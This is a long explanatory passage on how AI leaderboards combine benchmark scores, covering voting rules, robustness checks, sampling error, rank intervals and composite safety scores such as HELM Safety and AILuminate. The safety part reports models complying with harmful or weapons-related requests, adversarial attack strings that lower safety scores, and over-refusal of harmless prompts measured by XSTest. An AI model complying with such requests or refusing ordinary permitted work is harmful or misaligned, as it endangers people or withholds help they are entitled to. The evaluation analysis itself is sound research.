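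In a Kemeny consensus, the order of two models can depend on a third. Palmyra X5 ranks below Gemini 2.0 Flash and Maverick only because both of them beat GPT-4.1 mini, which beats Palmyra X5. Without GPT-4.1 mini, the other three would be tied with one another, and any order would be equally good.

Finding the consensus ranking is easy for four models, which have 24 possible orders, but eleven models have almost 40 million. The general problem is computationally hard, though good approximations exist. *LLMs Judge Themselves* (2025), in which language models rank one another's answers, adopted the Kemeny rule after comparing it with several others, including the Borda count. The Kemeny rankings agreed best and most consistently with those of human judges.

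A median rank is a model's middle position when its ranks on all the tests are put in order. Maverick's median is 3, GPT-4.1 mini's is 4, and Gemini 2.0 Flash and Palmyra X5 both have 4.5. One extreme result cannot move a model far, so Palmyra X5 gets little credit for coming first on MRCR, and GPT-4.1 mini could fall to last place on En.Mc without changing its median. The median rank also violates independence, because removing Llama 4 Scout, which is eighth by mean score, improves GPT-4.1 mini's median from 4 to 3 and ties it with Maverick.

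A partial order ranks one model above another only if it is at least as good on every component and better on at least one. *Partial Rankings of Optimizers* (Rodemann and Blocher, 2024) uses this definition to compare algorithms for training neural networks by speed and final performance. A partial order can satisfy unanimity and independence without a dictator because it can leave some pairs unranked.

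On HELM Long Context, a partial order ranks only the 25 pairs of models that no reweighting can reverse. Among the top five models, it ranks only one pair, GPT-4.1 above GPT-4.1 mini. A tiny gap on one component can be enough to leave a pair unranked. GPT-4.1 doesn't rank above Maverick because it trails by 0.001 on MRCR, or above Llama 4 Scout because it trails by 0.002 on En.Sum. This happens more often as the number of components grows.

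Partial orders can still provide information about the tests themselves. Rodemann and Blocher made a partial order of training methods for each of eight training problems and measured how typical each order was of the whole collection. The least typical order came from training an older type of network on *War and Peace*, where plain gradient descent beat two methods designed to improve on it. Someone interested in modern networks might drop that problem because of its unusual order, which an average would have hidden.

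### Similar components as a voting bloc

Majority-based rules limit how much one component can dominate a ranking through the spread of its scores, but a group of similar components can still dominate it. *Pluralistic Leaderboards* (Haghtalab, Procaccia and colleagues, 2026) shows this problem with human voters. If 60% of users rank six models from *a* to *f* and the other 40% rank them in the opposite order, pairwise majority gives the larger group's ranking. A user from the smaller group who tries the top three models then finds only the three they like least.

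The paper's second example has the same majority percentages for every pair as the first, but every user's favourite is among the top three. Pairwise results alone therefore cannot distinguish a leaderboard that serves everyone from one that ignores a large minority. Haghtalab and colleagues propose a method that reserves places near the top for models that a large enough group favours.

Near-duplicate tests can form the same kind of bloc. If Stanford CRFM had used a third RULER test in place of En.Sum, three of the five tests would have been RULER tests. Whenever those three ranked two models in the same order, they would have formed a majority, and the other two tests would have had no effect. With a mean score, a large enough lead on the other two tests could still outweigh the three RULER results.

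### What changed when researchers re-ranked benchmarks

In *What are the best systems?* (2022), Colombo, Noiry and colleagues proposed replacing the average with the Kemeny consensus. Their example has three systems and six tasks, and lower scores are better. The systems score 10, 13 and 15 on one task, and their scores differ by at most 2 on each of the others. The average ranks the systems in the same order as the task with the widest spread, while the Kemeny consensus reverses that order.

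For real benchmarks, Colombo and colleagues approximated the consensus with a Borda count, so their results compare average scores with the order that a mean win rate would give. The two methods chose the same winner on GLUE, SuperGLUE and XTREME, a benchmark of tasks in many languages, but differed more on the rest of the order. On XTREME, the third-best system by average score came sixth by Borda count. When they dropped tasks at random, the Borda rankings stayed closer to their original order than the average-score rankings did.

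*Vote'n'Rank* (Rofin, Mikhailov and colleagues, 2022) applied a wider set of rules to GLUE and SuperGLUE. All the complete rankings kept the same system at the top of GLUE, but the human baseline rose by up to 13 places. On SuperGLUE, humans came first under three of the rules. They did best on several individual tasks, and rules that reward first places give this more weight than an average does. Whether AI systems could be said to have overtaken humans on these benchmarks depended partly on how the leaderboard combined the tasks.

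They also measured how often a new system changed the order of existing ones. Starting with two randomly chosen systems from GLUE, they added the others one at a time and repeated the experiment 50 times:

| Rule | How it ranks systems | Average number of order changes | Tied systems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean score | By average score | 0 | 1 |
| Copeland | By majority wins minus majority defeats | 2.8 | 6 |
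| Minimax | By the size of the worst majority defeat | 2.9 | 21 |
| Plurality | By the number of first places | 5.3 | 25 |
| Borda | By the number of wins on all tasks | 8.0 | 0 |
| Dowdall | By points of 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on for each place | 9.1 | 0 |

The mean score is the only one of these rules with no order changes, and the only one that gives more influence to tasks with widely spread scores. Among the others, Copeland's rule has the fewest order changes and relatively few ties. On HELM Long Context, it ties Gemini 2.0 Flash and Maverick for second place, followed by GPT-4.1 mini and Palmyra X5, which also tie.

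Changing the task weights can also change which system wins a majority vote. Rofin and colleagues searched for weights that would make each of the 22 systems on SuperGLUE a Condorcet winner, and found them for 10. Google's T5 wins if two reading tests count for half each and the other tasks count for nothing. No weights would make RoBERTa, another language model, the winner.

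## Checking whether a ranking survives noise and other reasonable choices

Five different models have come second on HELM Long Context, depending on the scale and the ranking rule. A builder can check for this instability before publishing a ranking. Six checks cover most of it, and each changes only one thing.

| Check | What it means if the order changes |
|---|---|
| Drop one component at a time | A single test decides the order |
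| Vary the weights at random | The order depends on the exact weights |
| Change the normalization or the ranking rule | The order depends on a technical choice |
| Resample the items | The gaps are small enough to be luck |
| Resample the components | The order may not hold on other tests of the same kind |
| Remove models | The order of two models depends on a third |

### Dropping tests and varying weights

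Dropping one test at a time takes only a few minutes in a spreadsheet. On HELM Long Context, GPT-4.1 stays first whichever test goes. The places behind it are less secure:

| Test dropped | Second | Third | Fourth | Fifth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | GPT-4.1 mini | Gemini 2.0 Flash | Palmyra X5 | Llama 4 Maverick |
| RULER SQuAD | Palmyra X5 | GPT-4.1 mini | Llama 4 Maverick | Nova Premier |
| RULER HotPotQA | Gemini 2.0 Flash | Palmyra X5 | Llama 4 Maverick | GPT-4.1 mini |
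| ∞Bench En.MC | GPT-4.1 mini | Gemini 2.0 Flash | Palmyra X5 | Llama 4 Maverick |
| ∞Bench En.Sum | GPT-4.1 mini | Gemini 2.0 Flash | Palmyra X5 | Llama 4 Maverick |
| OpenAI-MRCR | GPT-4.1 mini | Gemini 2.0 Flash | Llama 4 Maverick | Palmyra X5 |

The two RULER tests, which have the largest influence shares, also cause the largest changes when dropped. Dropping one test at a time can miss the influence of two similar tests, because the remaining one still affects the ranking in the same way. Builders should therefore also drop whole groups of related tests. With both RULER tests removed, GPT-4.1 mini falls to seventh.

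Some conclusions from a leaderboard are more stable than others. *Safety-Flag* (2026) compares five systems that flag harmful content. Dropping the dataset BeaverTails didn't change their order on F1, a measure of accuracy. But the rank correlation for calibration error fell to 0.90, which with five systems means that one neighbouring pair swapped places.

For the second check, the builder draws random weights, ranks the models, and repeats this a few thousand times. If every possible weighting of the five HELM tests is equally likely, GPT-4.1 comes first in about 99% of the draws. GPT-4.1 mini beats Gemini 2.0 Flash in only 49%, so someone with no view on the weights has little basis for ranking it second ahead of Gemini. Most builders do have a view, and a narrower range suits them better. If each weight is drawn at random from between 10% and 30%, and the five are then rescaled to add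 up to 100%, GPT-4.1 always comes first and GPT-4.1 mini beats Gemini 2.0 Flash about 62% of the time.

The third check recomputes the ranking with other normalizations and rules, as earlier sections did for this table. It should include only methods that the builder would defend. Nova Premier came second under relative error reduction with GPT-4.1 as the baseline, but that result depended on GPT-4.1's three errors on En.MC, so it is a poor reason to doubt the published order.

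### The sampling error of the HELM table

The first three checks treat the scores as exact. But Mai and Attia (2025), in *HELM Long Context*, sampled only 100 items for each test, and another 100 would have given somewhat different scores. If a model gets a proportion $p$ of $n$ items right, the standard error of its score is

$$\mathrm{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}.$$

For an accuracy of 0.8 on 100 items, this is 0.04. Errors on different tests partly cancel in the mean:

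$$\mathrm{SE}(C) = \frac{1}{5}\sqrt{\mathrm{SE}_1^2 + \mathrm{SE}_2^2 + \dots + \mathrm{SE}_5^2}.$$

GPT-4.1 mini's standard errors are 0.038 on SQuAD, 0.048 on HotPotQA and 0.038 on En.MC. These three alone give its mean a standard error of 0.0145.

The formula assumes a binomial distribution, in which each item is right or wrong and the items are independent draws from a large pool. En.Sum and MRCR give partial credit, so the formula doesn't strictly fit them. It still gives an upper limit on their standard errors, because scores between 0 and 1 vary most when every score is either 0 or 1. Using that limit for both tests raises the standard error of GPT-4.1 mini's mean to 0.018. The true value is probably near 0.015, since partial-credit scores usually vary much less than that.

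The models in second to fifth place are within 0.011 of one another, less than one standard error. If the errors of two models are independent, the difference between their means has a standard error of about 0.021, about ten times GPT-4.1 mini's lead of 0.0022 over Gemini 2.0 Flash. Even if that lead were exact, Gemini 2.0 Flash would score higher on about 46% of new sets of items. Reducing the standard error to half the lead would take more than 30,000 items per test. GPT-4.1's lead of 0.058 over GPT-4.1 mini is between 2.4 and 3.1 standard errors, depending on how much the partial-credit scores vary.

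Items may also not be independent. If several En.MC questions concern the same novel, a model that misreads the novel may miss all of them, and the true error is larger than the formula suggests. *SOTA or Luck?* (2026) tested the effect of such groupings on coding tasks from software repositories. The leading tier, meaning the models whose scores were too close to the top score to tell apart, contained 13 models when the resampling ignored repositories, 12 when it kept each repository's share of the tasks fixed, and only 4 when it allowed for effects shared by all tasks from one repository. A first-placed model's score tends to be inflated because good luck helped it come first. The likely inflation was 1.1 to 1.2 percentage points, depending on the resampling method.

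### Comparing models on the same items

The errors that two models share because they take the same items cancel in a paired comparison. Suppose that one model alone solves $b$ of the $n$ items and the other alone solves $c$. The standard error of the difference between their scores is

$$\frac{1}{n}\sqrt{b + c - \frac{(b-c)^2}{n}}.$$

The standard error of the gap between two models' scores depends on how many items only one of them solves. On HotPotQA, GPT-4.1 mini solved 64 items and Gemini 2.0 Flash solved 55. If their answers were unrelated, they would disagree on about 49 items, and their nine-point gap would have a standard error of 6.9 points. If they disagreed on only 25 items, it would be 4.9 points. It would reach its minimum, 2.9 points, if GPT-4.1 mini solved every item that Gemini 2.0 Flash solved. HELM publishes every model response, so readers can count the disagreements.

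*TraceDance* (2026) shows how much pairing can help. It compares nine models on 107 small benchmarks built from records of AI agents at work. Claude Opus 4.8 passed 33.5% and DeepSeek-V4-Pro 29.3%, with largely overlapping 95% confidence intervals of 28.7 to 38.2 and 24.8 to 34.0. If the errors were independent, the 4.2-point gap would have a margin of about ±6.6 points and could easily be luck. But the interval for the gap itself, calculated by resampling the same benchmarks for all the models, runs from 1.7 to 6.6, so the lead is significant, though readers who check only whether error bars overlap would miss it.

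Second place on HELM Long Context remains uncertain even when models are compared item by item. If two models' results had a correlation of 0.5 across items, the standard error of the difference would fall from 0.021 to 0.015, which is still about seven times GPT-4.1 mini's lead.

Resampling gives the same information without a formula. The builder draws 100 items with replacement from each test, scores every model on them, and repeats this thousands of times. Each draw must be the same for all models, or the benefit of pairing is lost. *How Reproducible Are Evaluation Conclusions?* (2026) resampled its own table of eight models this way and found that the full ranking was not stable.

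Some published checks are easier to pass than they look. *Knowledge Index of Noah's Ark* (2026), a knowledge test with 899 items, reranked the models on random subsets of its items. With 90% of the items, the top model kept first place every time, but this was almost guaranteed because each subset was nearly the whole test. With half the items, the top model still came first in 94% of draws. According to the paper, the test can't resolve gaps below about 2 points.

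### Real differences and noise in a dominant component

A component can dominate because the models really differ on it or because its scores are noisy. To tell the two apart, subtract the error variance from the variance between models. What remains estimates the variance that real differences produce. For the three HELM tests with right-or-wrong items:

| Test | Standard deviation between models | Standard error from 100 items | Noise as a share of the variance | Standard deviation without noise |
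|---|---|---|---|---|
| RULER SQuAD | 0.106 | 0.043 | 17% | 0.096 |
| RULER HotPotQA | 0.104 | 0.049 | 22% | 0.092 |
| ∞Bench En.MC | 0.063 | 0.035 | 31% | 0.053 |

The noise shares are probably too high, because a hard set of questions lowers every model's score and so adds little to the spread between models. Even at these shares, most of the spread on the RULER tests is real. Subtracting the noise raises SQuAD's spread from 1.7 to 1.8 times En.MC's, so noise doesn't explain why the RULER tests dominate.

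On a 50-item test where models score around 0.50 with a standard deviation of 0.08, the variance between models is 0.0064 and the error variance is 0.25/50, or 0.0050, so about 78% of the spread could be noise. In a plain average, this test would have more influence than En.MC if both correlated equally with the composite. Adding items would reduce its influence and make the composite more accurate. Cutting its weight would also reduce the noise, but it would reduce the contribution of any real information the test provides.

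For En.Sum and MRCR, the binomial limit is too loose to be useful. On En.Sum, it would allow noise to account for nearly three times the observed variance. A reader would need the scores on individual items to subtract the noise properly. A simple alternative for any test is to split its items into two random halves and correlate the models' scores on them. If noise dominates, the models will rank differently on the two halves.

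Variation between runs and between automated judges is also part of the error. With $n$ items, $r$ runs per item and $J$ judges, the error variance of a model's score on a component is roughly

$$\frac{\sigma_{\text{items}}^2}{n} + \frac{\sigma_{\text{runs}}^2}{nr} + \frac{\sigma_{\text{judges}}^2}{J}.$$

When each item is run once, the binomial formula already covers the first two terms, because a right-or-wrong result has variance $p(1-p)$ whether the variation comes from the choice of question or from randomness in the answer. Running each item more times shrinks only the second term.

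The third term is easy to overlook because adding items doesn't reduce it. A judge model that gives longer answers higher scores will raise the scores of the same wordy models on every item. To estimate this term, the builder has several judges score the same answers and measures how much each model's score, relative to the other models' scores, changes from judge to judge. *How Reproducible Are Evaluation Conclusions?* cites Messing's estimate that ordinary standard errors are 40 to 60% too small because they leave out variation between judges and between phrasings of the question. If a standard error is 50% too small, the correct value is twice as large. HELM Long Context has no variation between judge models because simple programs score all five tests.

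### Resampling the components

A builder who chose five tests could usually have chosen five others. Resampling the components simulates that choice by drawing tests with replacement, so some count twice or more and others drop out. With five tests, there are 3,125 equally likely draws. GPT-4.1 comes first in about 99% of them, and GPT-4.1 mini ranks above Gemini 2.0 Flash in 51%.

With so few tests, the first figure is too optimistic. GPT-4.1 beats GPT-4.1 mini on all five tests, so no draw from those five can reverse their order, although a sixth test might. A paired t-test is more cautious because it treats the five gaps as a sample from a wider range of tests. Its t-value is 2.3, below the 2.8 needed for significance at the 5% level.

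Perlitz and colleagues resampled the scenarios in the early version of HELM, drawing 16 with replacement 1,000 times. They measured reliability by how closely each new ranking agreed with the original, and reported the lower end of the 95% interval to avoid overstating it. They found the choice of scenarios unreliable, since another equally valid set could easily have changed the ranking, the scores and the winner.

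The number of items mattered far less. Using a tenth of the items in each scenario produced nearly the same ranking, and using one in 400 still sorted the models into the same small groups. Perlitz and colleagues therefore advise builders on a tight budget to cut items but keep all the scenarios. Even the full benchmark, with 65,000 items, could only sort models into groups of about two, and Perlitz and colleagues called discussion of HELM's top model "pointless".

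These results are partly due to HELM's ranking rule at the time, the mean win rate, under which a tiny change in score can lower a model's rank. They also depend on treating the 16 scenarios as a sample from a larger pool. Perlitz and colleagues acknowledge that resampling would be the wrong test for a benchmark whose components cover every capability it is meant to measure. Resampling the HELM tests makes sense for someone who wants to know which model handles long inputs best in general, but not for a buyer who needs exactly those five long-context skills.

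Dehghani and colleagues had found the same sensitivity in 2021 by leaving tasks out. They ranked more than 55 models on every possible set of four of SuperGLUE's eight tasks. The 70 sets produced six different winners, and almost 60 of the 70 rankings disagreed about the top three. The rankings were easier to change because many of the models were variants of one design, with scores that were probably close, and because halving the number of tasks is a severe test.

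In recent studies, the choice of components was the main source of uncertainty in rankings. In *TraceDance*, resampling both the benchmarks and the items within them gave only slightly wider intervals than resampling the benchmarks alone. *Quantifying Ranking Uncertainty in LLM Benchmarks* (Neuhof and Benjamini, 2026) compared 15 models on MMLU's 57 subjects, using 100 questions per subject and 100 phrasings of the prompt. Every model had a clear rank when its 570,000 answers were treated as separate observations. When the subjects were treated as a sample, intervals overlapped and three models could each have been fourth. Treating the phrasings as a sample instead gave clear ranks again, even with only 57 phrasings. A ranking based on a huge number of answers can therefore look certain even though that certainty applies only to the subjects tested.

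The last check is to remove models one at a time and see whether the others stay in the same order. Rankings by mean score on fixed scales don't need this check, because removing one model doesn't change the scores of the rest. Other methods do. In an example from *Step 6* (Domínguez-Torreiro and Caperna, 2019), written for a training course on composite indicators, dropping the last of four candidates reverses a Borda count's order of the other three.

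### Reporting an interval of ranks

A builder can report these results as an interval of ranks, such as "second, with a range of second to seventh". Neuhof and Benjamini construct the interval by testing every pair of models on the same items or subjects. A model's best possible rank is one more than the number of models significantly better than it, and its worst is the total number of models minus the number significantly worse.

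If errors are independent, a gap between two means on HELM Long Context counts as significant when it exceeds about 0.042, or two standard errors. The table compares the resulting intervals with the ranges from two of the other checks. The scoring methods are the raw mean, chance correction, min–max, z-scores and the mean win rate.

| Model | Published place | Dropping one test | Five scoring methods | Sampling of items |
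|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 2 | 2–5 | 2–5 | 2–7 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 3 | 2–6 | 2–5 | 2–7 |
| Palmyra X5 | 4 | 2–5 | 2–4 | 2–7 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 5 | 4–5 | 2–5 | 2–7 |

Sampling error also gives Nova Premier and Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite possible ranks of 2 to 8, Llama 4 Scout 6 to 8, and each of the last three models 9 to 11. So the table supports one clear leader, a large middle group and a clear bottom three. Paired tests could narrow some of these ranges. But some of the 55 pairs will look significantly different by luck, and correcting for the number of comparisons, as Neuhof and Benjamini do, would widen other ranges.

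Taking the middle 95% of a model's places over many resamples is simpler than using pairwise tests but less reliable. Neuhof and Benjamini (2026), in *Rank Intervals for Leaderboards*, tried this on simulated models, some exactly tied. The resampling intervals covered all of the tied models' possible places 66% of the time, compared with 98% for intervals based on pairwise tests. Resampling does worse because it starts from the observed scores, in which chance has already separated the tied models.

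The same paper constructs intervals for a model's rank on a new task, which is often what a buyer wants to know. These intervals need many component tests. Under the paper's formula, five tests can guarantee at most about 62% coverage, and a 90% guarantee takes at least 39 tests.

Even a trivial gap becomes statistically significant with enough items, so Neuhof and Benjamini suggest setting a margin in advance and treating smaller gaps as ties. With a margin of 0.02, the models in second to fifth place on HELM Long Context would be tied, no matter how many items CRFM had used.

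### What the OECD and the Joint Research Centre recommend

Checking one choice at a time can miss the effect of combinations. A model might keep its rank when either the weights or the normalization changes, but lose it when both change. The handbook by the OECD and the European Commission's Joint Research Centre therefore recommends varying everything at once, which is called uncertainty analysis. The builder lists the uncertain choices, including which indicators to use, errors in the data, how to fill in missing values, normalization, weights and the aggregation rule. A computer then picks one option for each at random, calculates the ranking, and repeats this thousands of times. The handbook's example reports each country's median rank with the 5th and 95th percentiles.

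Sensitivity analysis then finds out which choices cause the movement. For a choice $X_i$ and an outcome $Y$, such as a country's rank, the first-order index is

$$S_i = \frac{\mathrm{Var}\big(\mathrm{E}[Y \mid X_i]\big)}{\mathrm{Var}(Y)}.$$

This is the same correlation ratio as before, computed for one of the builder's choices instead of a component. A second index, the total effect, also includes the variance from that choice's interactions with other choices.

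The handbook applies this to the Technology Achievement Index, which ranks countries on eight indicators such as patents and internet use. Randomly varying the choices behind the index moved the 23 countries tested by almost three places on average. The aggregation rule accounted for 25% of the variation in this average shift, and leaving out an indicator for 15%. The choice of which of 20 experts supplied the weights accounted for 7%, the method of turning their opinions into weights for 4%, and normalization for almost nothing. The remaining half came from interactions between these choices, which varying one choice at a time would have missed. The ranking became much more stable when the analysts fixed the rule as a weighted average, so the handbook advises developers to agree on the rule first.

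The weighted averages in the handbook's example used only min–max scaling or z-scores, which both give the indicators similar spreads, so the example doesn't show that normalization is harmless for an AI leaderboard. On HELM Long Context, the large change comes from switching between raw scores and either of these methods.

Neuhof and Benjamini point out that AI leaderboards typically publish each rank as a single number. HELM Long Context gives no error bars, and its announcement reports no results under other weights or aggregation rules. Epoch AI gives a 90% interval for each model's score on its Capabilities Index, but this isn't an interval for the model's rank. *TraceDance* reports rank intervals from resampled benchmarks and items, which cover sampling error but not the choice of weights or aggregation rule.

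All three lack the joint variation of choices and the sensitivity analysis. Country indexes can also get an outside audit, which is rare for AI leaderboards. The Joint Research Centre will audit an index at its developer's request, testing whether its ranks hold under other weights, aggregation formulas and estimates of missing data. In one such audit, the Joint Research Centre (2017) judged the index statistically coherent but found the ranks robust for only about a third of the countries.

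## Reading a composite safety score

A composite safety score can rank the more dangerous model first even when the ranking passes every check for noise, weights and normalization. This can happen because most composite safety scores are averages, like many capability scores.

### Why safety tests are hard to combine

Harms differ enormously in severity, but a pass rate counts every failed item equally. Insulting a user lowers the pass rate as much as explaining how to grow a dangerous virus.

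Rare failures also matter more in safety than in most capability tests. A coding assistant that solves 99% of tasks is somewhat better than one that solves 90%. But an attacker seeking help with a weapon can keep trying. If attempts are independent, ten attempts get at least one answer 65% of the time from a model that complies with 10% of such requests, and 10% of the time from one that complies with 1%.

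Refusing too much is also a failure. A model that refused every request would get a perfect score on a test of only harmful requests, but it would be useless. A safety composite therefore needs a component that rewards answering harmless questions. This component trades off against the others, since a developer can often improve the refusal scores by making the model more cautious about everything.

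### One example under several rules

Suppose two models take four safety tests. The first uses adversarial prompts, which are written to trick a model into breaking its rules. The others cover bias, toxic language and severe hazards, such as requests for help with weapons that could kill many people. The scores are pass rates, and each test has a nominal weight of 25%.

| Component | Model A | Model B | Effect on A's lead |
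|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial prompts | 0.95 | 0.70 | +0.0625 |
| Bias | 0.90 | 0.93 | −0.0075 |
| Toxicity | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0 |
| Severe hazards | 0.90 | 0.99 | −0.0225 |
| Mean | 0.9325 | 0.9000 | +0.0325 |

Model A wins on the mean, although it fails ten times as often on severe hazards (10% against 1%). Its lead on adversarial prompts makes up for that deficit almost three times over. This is compensation, and any plain average allows it. Other rules give different answers:

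| Rule | Model A | Model B | Preferred model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 0.9325 | 0.9000 | A |
| Geometric mean | 0.932 | 0.891 | A |
| Worst component | 0.90 | 0.70 | A |
| Components won, with one tie | 1 | 2 | B |
| Floor of 0.98 on severe hazards | Fails | Passes | B |
| Weighted failures, with a severe one counting as 100 (lower is better) | 10.2 | 1.4 | B |

Ranking models by their worst component stops a high score on one component from offsetting a low score on another, but it ignores how serious each failure is. Here it still picks A, because B's lowest score is 0.70, on adversarial prompts. Model A could fail 29% of the severe-hazard prompts and still rank first.

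Counting wins picks B, but it would do so even if B led by only 0.001 on severe hazards.

### Floors

A floor is a minimum score that a system must reach on a component. With a floor of 0.98 on severe hazards, A fails regardless of its scores on the other three tests. A builder can then rank the models that pass by their mean. To set the floor, the builder only has to decide which results are unacceptable, not how many insults are as bad as one set of weapon instructions.

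Floors have two practical problems. They create a sharp cutoff, so a model at 0.979 fails and one at 0.980 passes, and they require many test items because the failures that matter are rare. On a test with 100 items, a model whose true failure rate is 3% has a 42% chance of scoring 0.98 or better. If B's score of 0.99 came from one failure in 100, its true failure rate could plausibly be as high as 4.7% (the upper end of a one-sided 95% interval), so the result wouldn't establish that B meets the floor. With ten failures in 1,000 items, the upper end would be about 1.7%, and B would clearly pass. Even a model that makes no mistakes must be tested on at least 149 items to establish, with 95% confidence, that it fails less than 2% of the time.

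If a composite only requires a minimum score on severe hazards, a model that refuses every request would also pass. The composite's builder can prevent this by also requiring models to answer a minimum share of harmless requests.

### Severity weights

Severity weights count each failure in proportion to the harm it does. If a severe failure counts as 100 ordinary ones, the two totals are

$$\text{A: } 0.05 + 0.10 + 0.02 + 100 \times 0.10 = 10.17$$

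$$\text{B: } 0.30 + 0.07 + 0.02 + 100 \times 0.01 = 1.39$$

Nobody can justify a weight of exactly 100, but the exact number hardly matters in this example, because Model B has the lower total whenever a severe failure counts as more than about 2.4 ordinary ones. If the score's builder publishes that break-even point, readers can judge for themselves whether the weight should be higher.

Severity weights also fix the worst-component rule. If the rule compares weighted failures instead of pass rates, A's worst result is 10 and B's is 1, so the rule selects B.

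With a weight of 100, severe hazards have 97% of the nominal weight and account for more than all of B's advantage. The component dominates the score, which in this case is what the builder wants. A safety score should follow the severe hazards when the models differ on them, because the other differences are small next to the harm at stake. The severe-hazard test must then be reliable enough to justify that influence, since the weight multiplies its noise along with its signal. If one model fails one item on a 100-item test and another fails two, their weighted totals would differ by a full point, with a standard error of about 1.7.

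The argument for B is weakest on adversarial prompts, where B scores 0.70. If those prompts include tricks for extracting weapon instructions, some of the 30% that B fails are severe failures too. If more than about 35% of the adversarial failures are severe for both models, A has the lower weighted total. A reader therefore needs to know which requests the adversarial test contains before choosing a model. A builder can avoid this ambiguity by grouping failures by the harm they could cause instead of by the test that revealed them.

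### HELM Safety

Stanford CRFM launched HELM Safety in November 2024 with results for 24 models. *HELM Safety* (Kaiyom, Ahmed and colleagues, 2024) describes five tests that cover violence, fraud, discrimination, sexual content, harassment and deception. Each test gives a score from 0 to 1, and the composite is the plain mean, so every test has a nominal weight of 20%. The paper describes no floor or severity weights.

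The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, uses scores from this leaderboard as evidence when it grades AI companies. The table gives influence shares for the six models listed by the Future of Life Institute (2025) and the eight in its *AI Safety Index* (2026). The table uses the mean of all five tests for both sets of models.

| Test | What it tests | Share, November 2025 | Share, May 2026 |
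|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench | Harmful requests, for example about chemical weapons or misinformation | 82% | 23% |
| BBQ | Social bias, with multiple-choice questions | 5% | 58% |
| SimpleSafetyTests | Short, obviously harmful requests | 9% | 6% |
| AnthropicRedTeam | Attempts by testers to provoke harmful answers | 4% | 3% |
| XSTest | Telling harmless requests from harmful ones | Under 1% | 10% |

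In November 2025, the composite ranked the six models in nearly the same order as HarmBench alone would have. The models scored between 0.40 and 0.98 on HarmBench and at least 0.92 on every other component. Only Gemini 2.5 Pro and Llama 4 Maverick, which scored 0.65 and 0.66 on HarmBench, would have switched places.

The XSTest component penalizes excessive caution. One of its prompts asks how to "kill" a Docker process, a routine software task, and a model fails if it refuses. All six models scored between 0.95 and 0.99, so the test had almost no influence on their relative composite scores. It became more important in 2026, when Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 0.75 and Z.ai's GLM 5.1 scored 0.46.

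By May 2026, BBQ had become the dominant component. Its largest outlier is Gemini 3.1 Pro, which scored 0.00. BBQ questions offer three answers, two social groups and "I don't know", so a model that guessed would get about a third of them right. According to AIMS's *BBQ*, a page on a Stanford site of item-level benchmark results, HELM runs the test as forced multiple choice and asks each question twice, once with too little context and once with enough to settle the answer. Even a strongly biased model should get some questions right when given enough context, so the most likely explanation for 0.00 is that the model's answers were not in the format the scoring program expected. Mistral Large 3 scored 0.14, also well below the level expected from guessing.

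So BBQ, the component with the most influence on this safety ranking, may partly measure whether a model follows an answer format. Without Gemini 3.1 Pro, BBQ's share is still 48%, and HarmBench's rises to 33%.

How an index treats a suspicious score also affects its ranking. The index gives Gemini 3.1 Pro an average of 0.87, which leaves out the suspicious score and covers only the other four. Including all five would lower the average to 0.70 and move the model from just behind Grok 4.3, in fourth place, to seventh of the eight. Leaving out a failed measurement may well be right, but then the model's average covers different tests from the other models' averages.

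Recomputing an average from its components takes a minute and catches such cases. The same index reports results from AIR-Bench, a collection of 5,694 tests based on regulations and company policies. Gemini 3.1 Pro's scores for the four areas of risk run from 0.81 to 0.85, but its reported average is 0.77. A weighted average with positive weights can't be lower than its lowest component, so at least one figure must be wrong or cover something else.

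The HELM Safety scores also contain a real case of compensation. GLM 5.1 averages 0.812 and DeepSeek V4 Pro 0.806:

| Test | GLM 5.1 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Effect on GLM 5.1's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench | 0.80 | 0.68 | +0.024 |
| BBQ | 1.00 | 0.49 | +0.102 |
| SimpleSafetyTests | 0.81 | 0.98 | −0.034 |
| AnthropicRedTeam | 0.99 | 0.98 | +0.002 |
| XSTest | 0.46 | 0.90 | −0.088 |
| Total | | | +0.006 |

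GLM 5.1 ranks higher even though it does much worse on obviously harmful requests and refuses or mishandles far more of the XSTest prompts. Its BBQ score makes up for both. GLM 5.1, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Mistral Large 3 would all fail if the composite required at least 0.95 on SimpleSafetyTests, which Kaiyom and colleagues call a "low bar".

A component's name can suggest a harder test than the one behind the score. The original HarmBench applies 16 attack methods to its harmful requests, while HELM puts each request to the model directly, as AIMS's *HarmBench* points out. Kaiyom and colleagues tested nine models with one automated attack, which adds a string of text designed to defeat a model's safeguards. Scores fell by 26% on average. Claude 3 Haiku dropped from second place to fourth, and the small Llama 3 8B rose from sixth to third. A leaderboard that used the attacked version would have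 ranked some models differently, even with the same weight on each component.

Kaiyom and colleagues warn that HELM Safety cannot show that a model is safe, because its tests don't cover every risk or examine any one risk in enough depth. They present it as a way to find out how models may be unsafe, and the five separate scores are more useful for that purpose than their mean.

### AILuminate

MLCommons, an industry consortium that runs AI benchmarks, takes a different approach in AILuminate. MLCommons' *Benchmark for general-purpose AI chat model* covers twelve categories of hazard, including indiscriminate weapons, child sexual exploitation, defamation, privacy and unqualified professional advice. Specialized AI models judge whether each response violates a written standard. The official test has 12,000 prompts, 1,000 per category, and the overall grade depends on the percentage of violating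 responses:

| Grade | Violating responses |
|---|---|
| Excellent | Less than 0.1% of all responses |
| Very Good | Less than half as many as the reference system |
| Good | 0.5 to 1.5 times as many |
| Fair | More than 1.5 times as many |
| Poor | More than 3 times as many |

The reference system combines results from the two best-scoring open-weight models with fewer than 15 billion parameters. A "Good" grade therefore means that a system is about as safe as the best small open models. MLCommons states that even high grades don't mean a system is free of risk.

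AILuminate compares failure rates, which suits rare failures better than comparing pass rates. If one model violates the standard 1% of the time and another 2%, their pass rates of 0.99 and 0.98 look nearly the same, but the second model violates it twice as often and may get a lower grade.

The overall grade still lets good results in some hazard categories offset bad results in others. Because every category has the same number of prompts, pooling the responses gives each category a weight of one twelfth, so financial advice without a disclaimer counts as much as help with a chemical weapon. Suppose the reference system violates the standard on 2% of prompts in every category. A system with 119 violations would have an overall violation rate just under 1% and earn "Very Good", even if all 119 were in the weapons category, where it would fail on about 12% of prompts. Even "Excellent" permits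 eleven violations, all of which could be in the weapons category.

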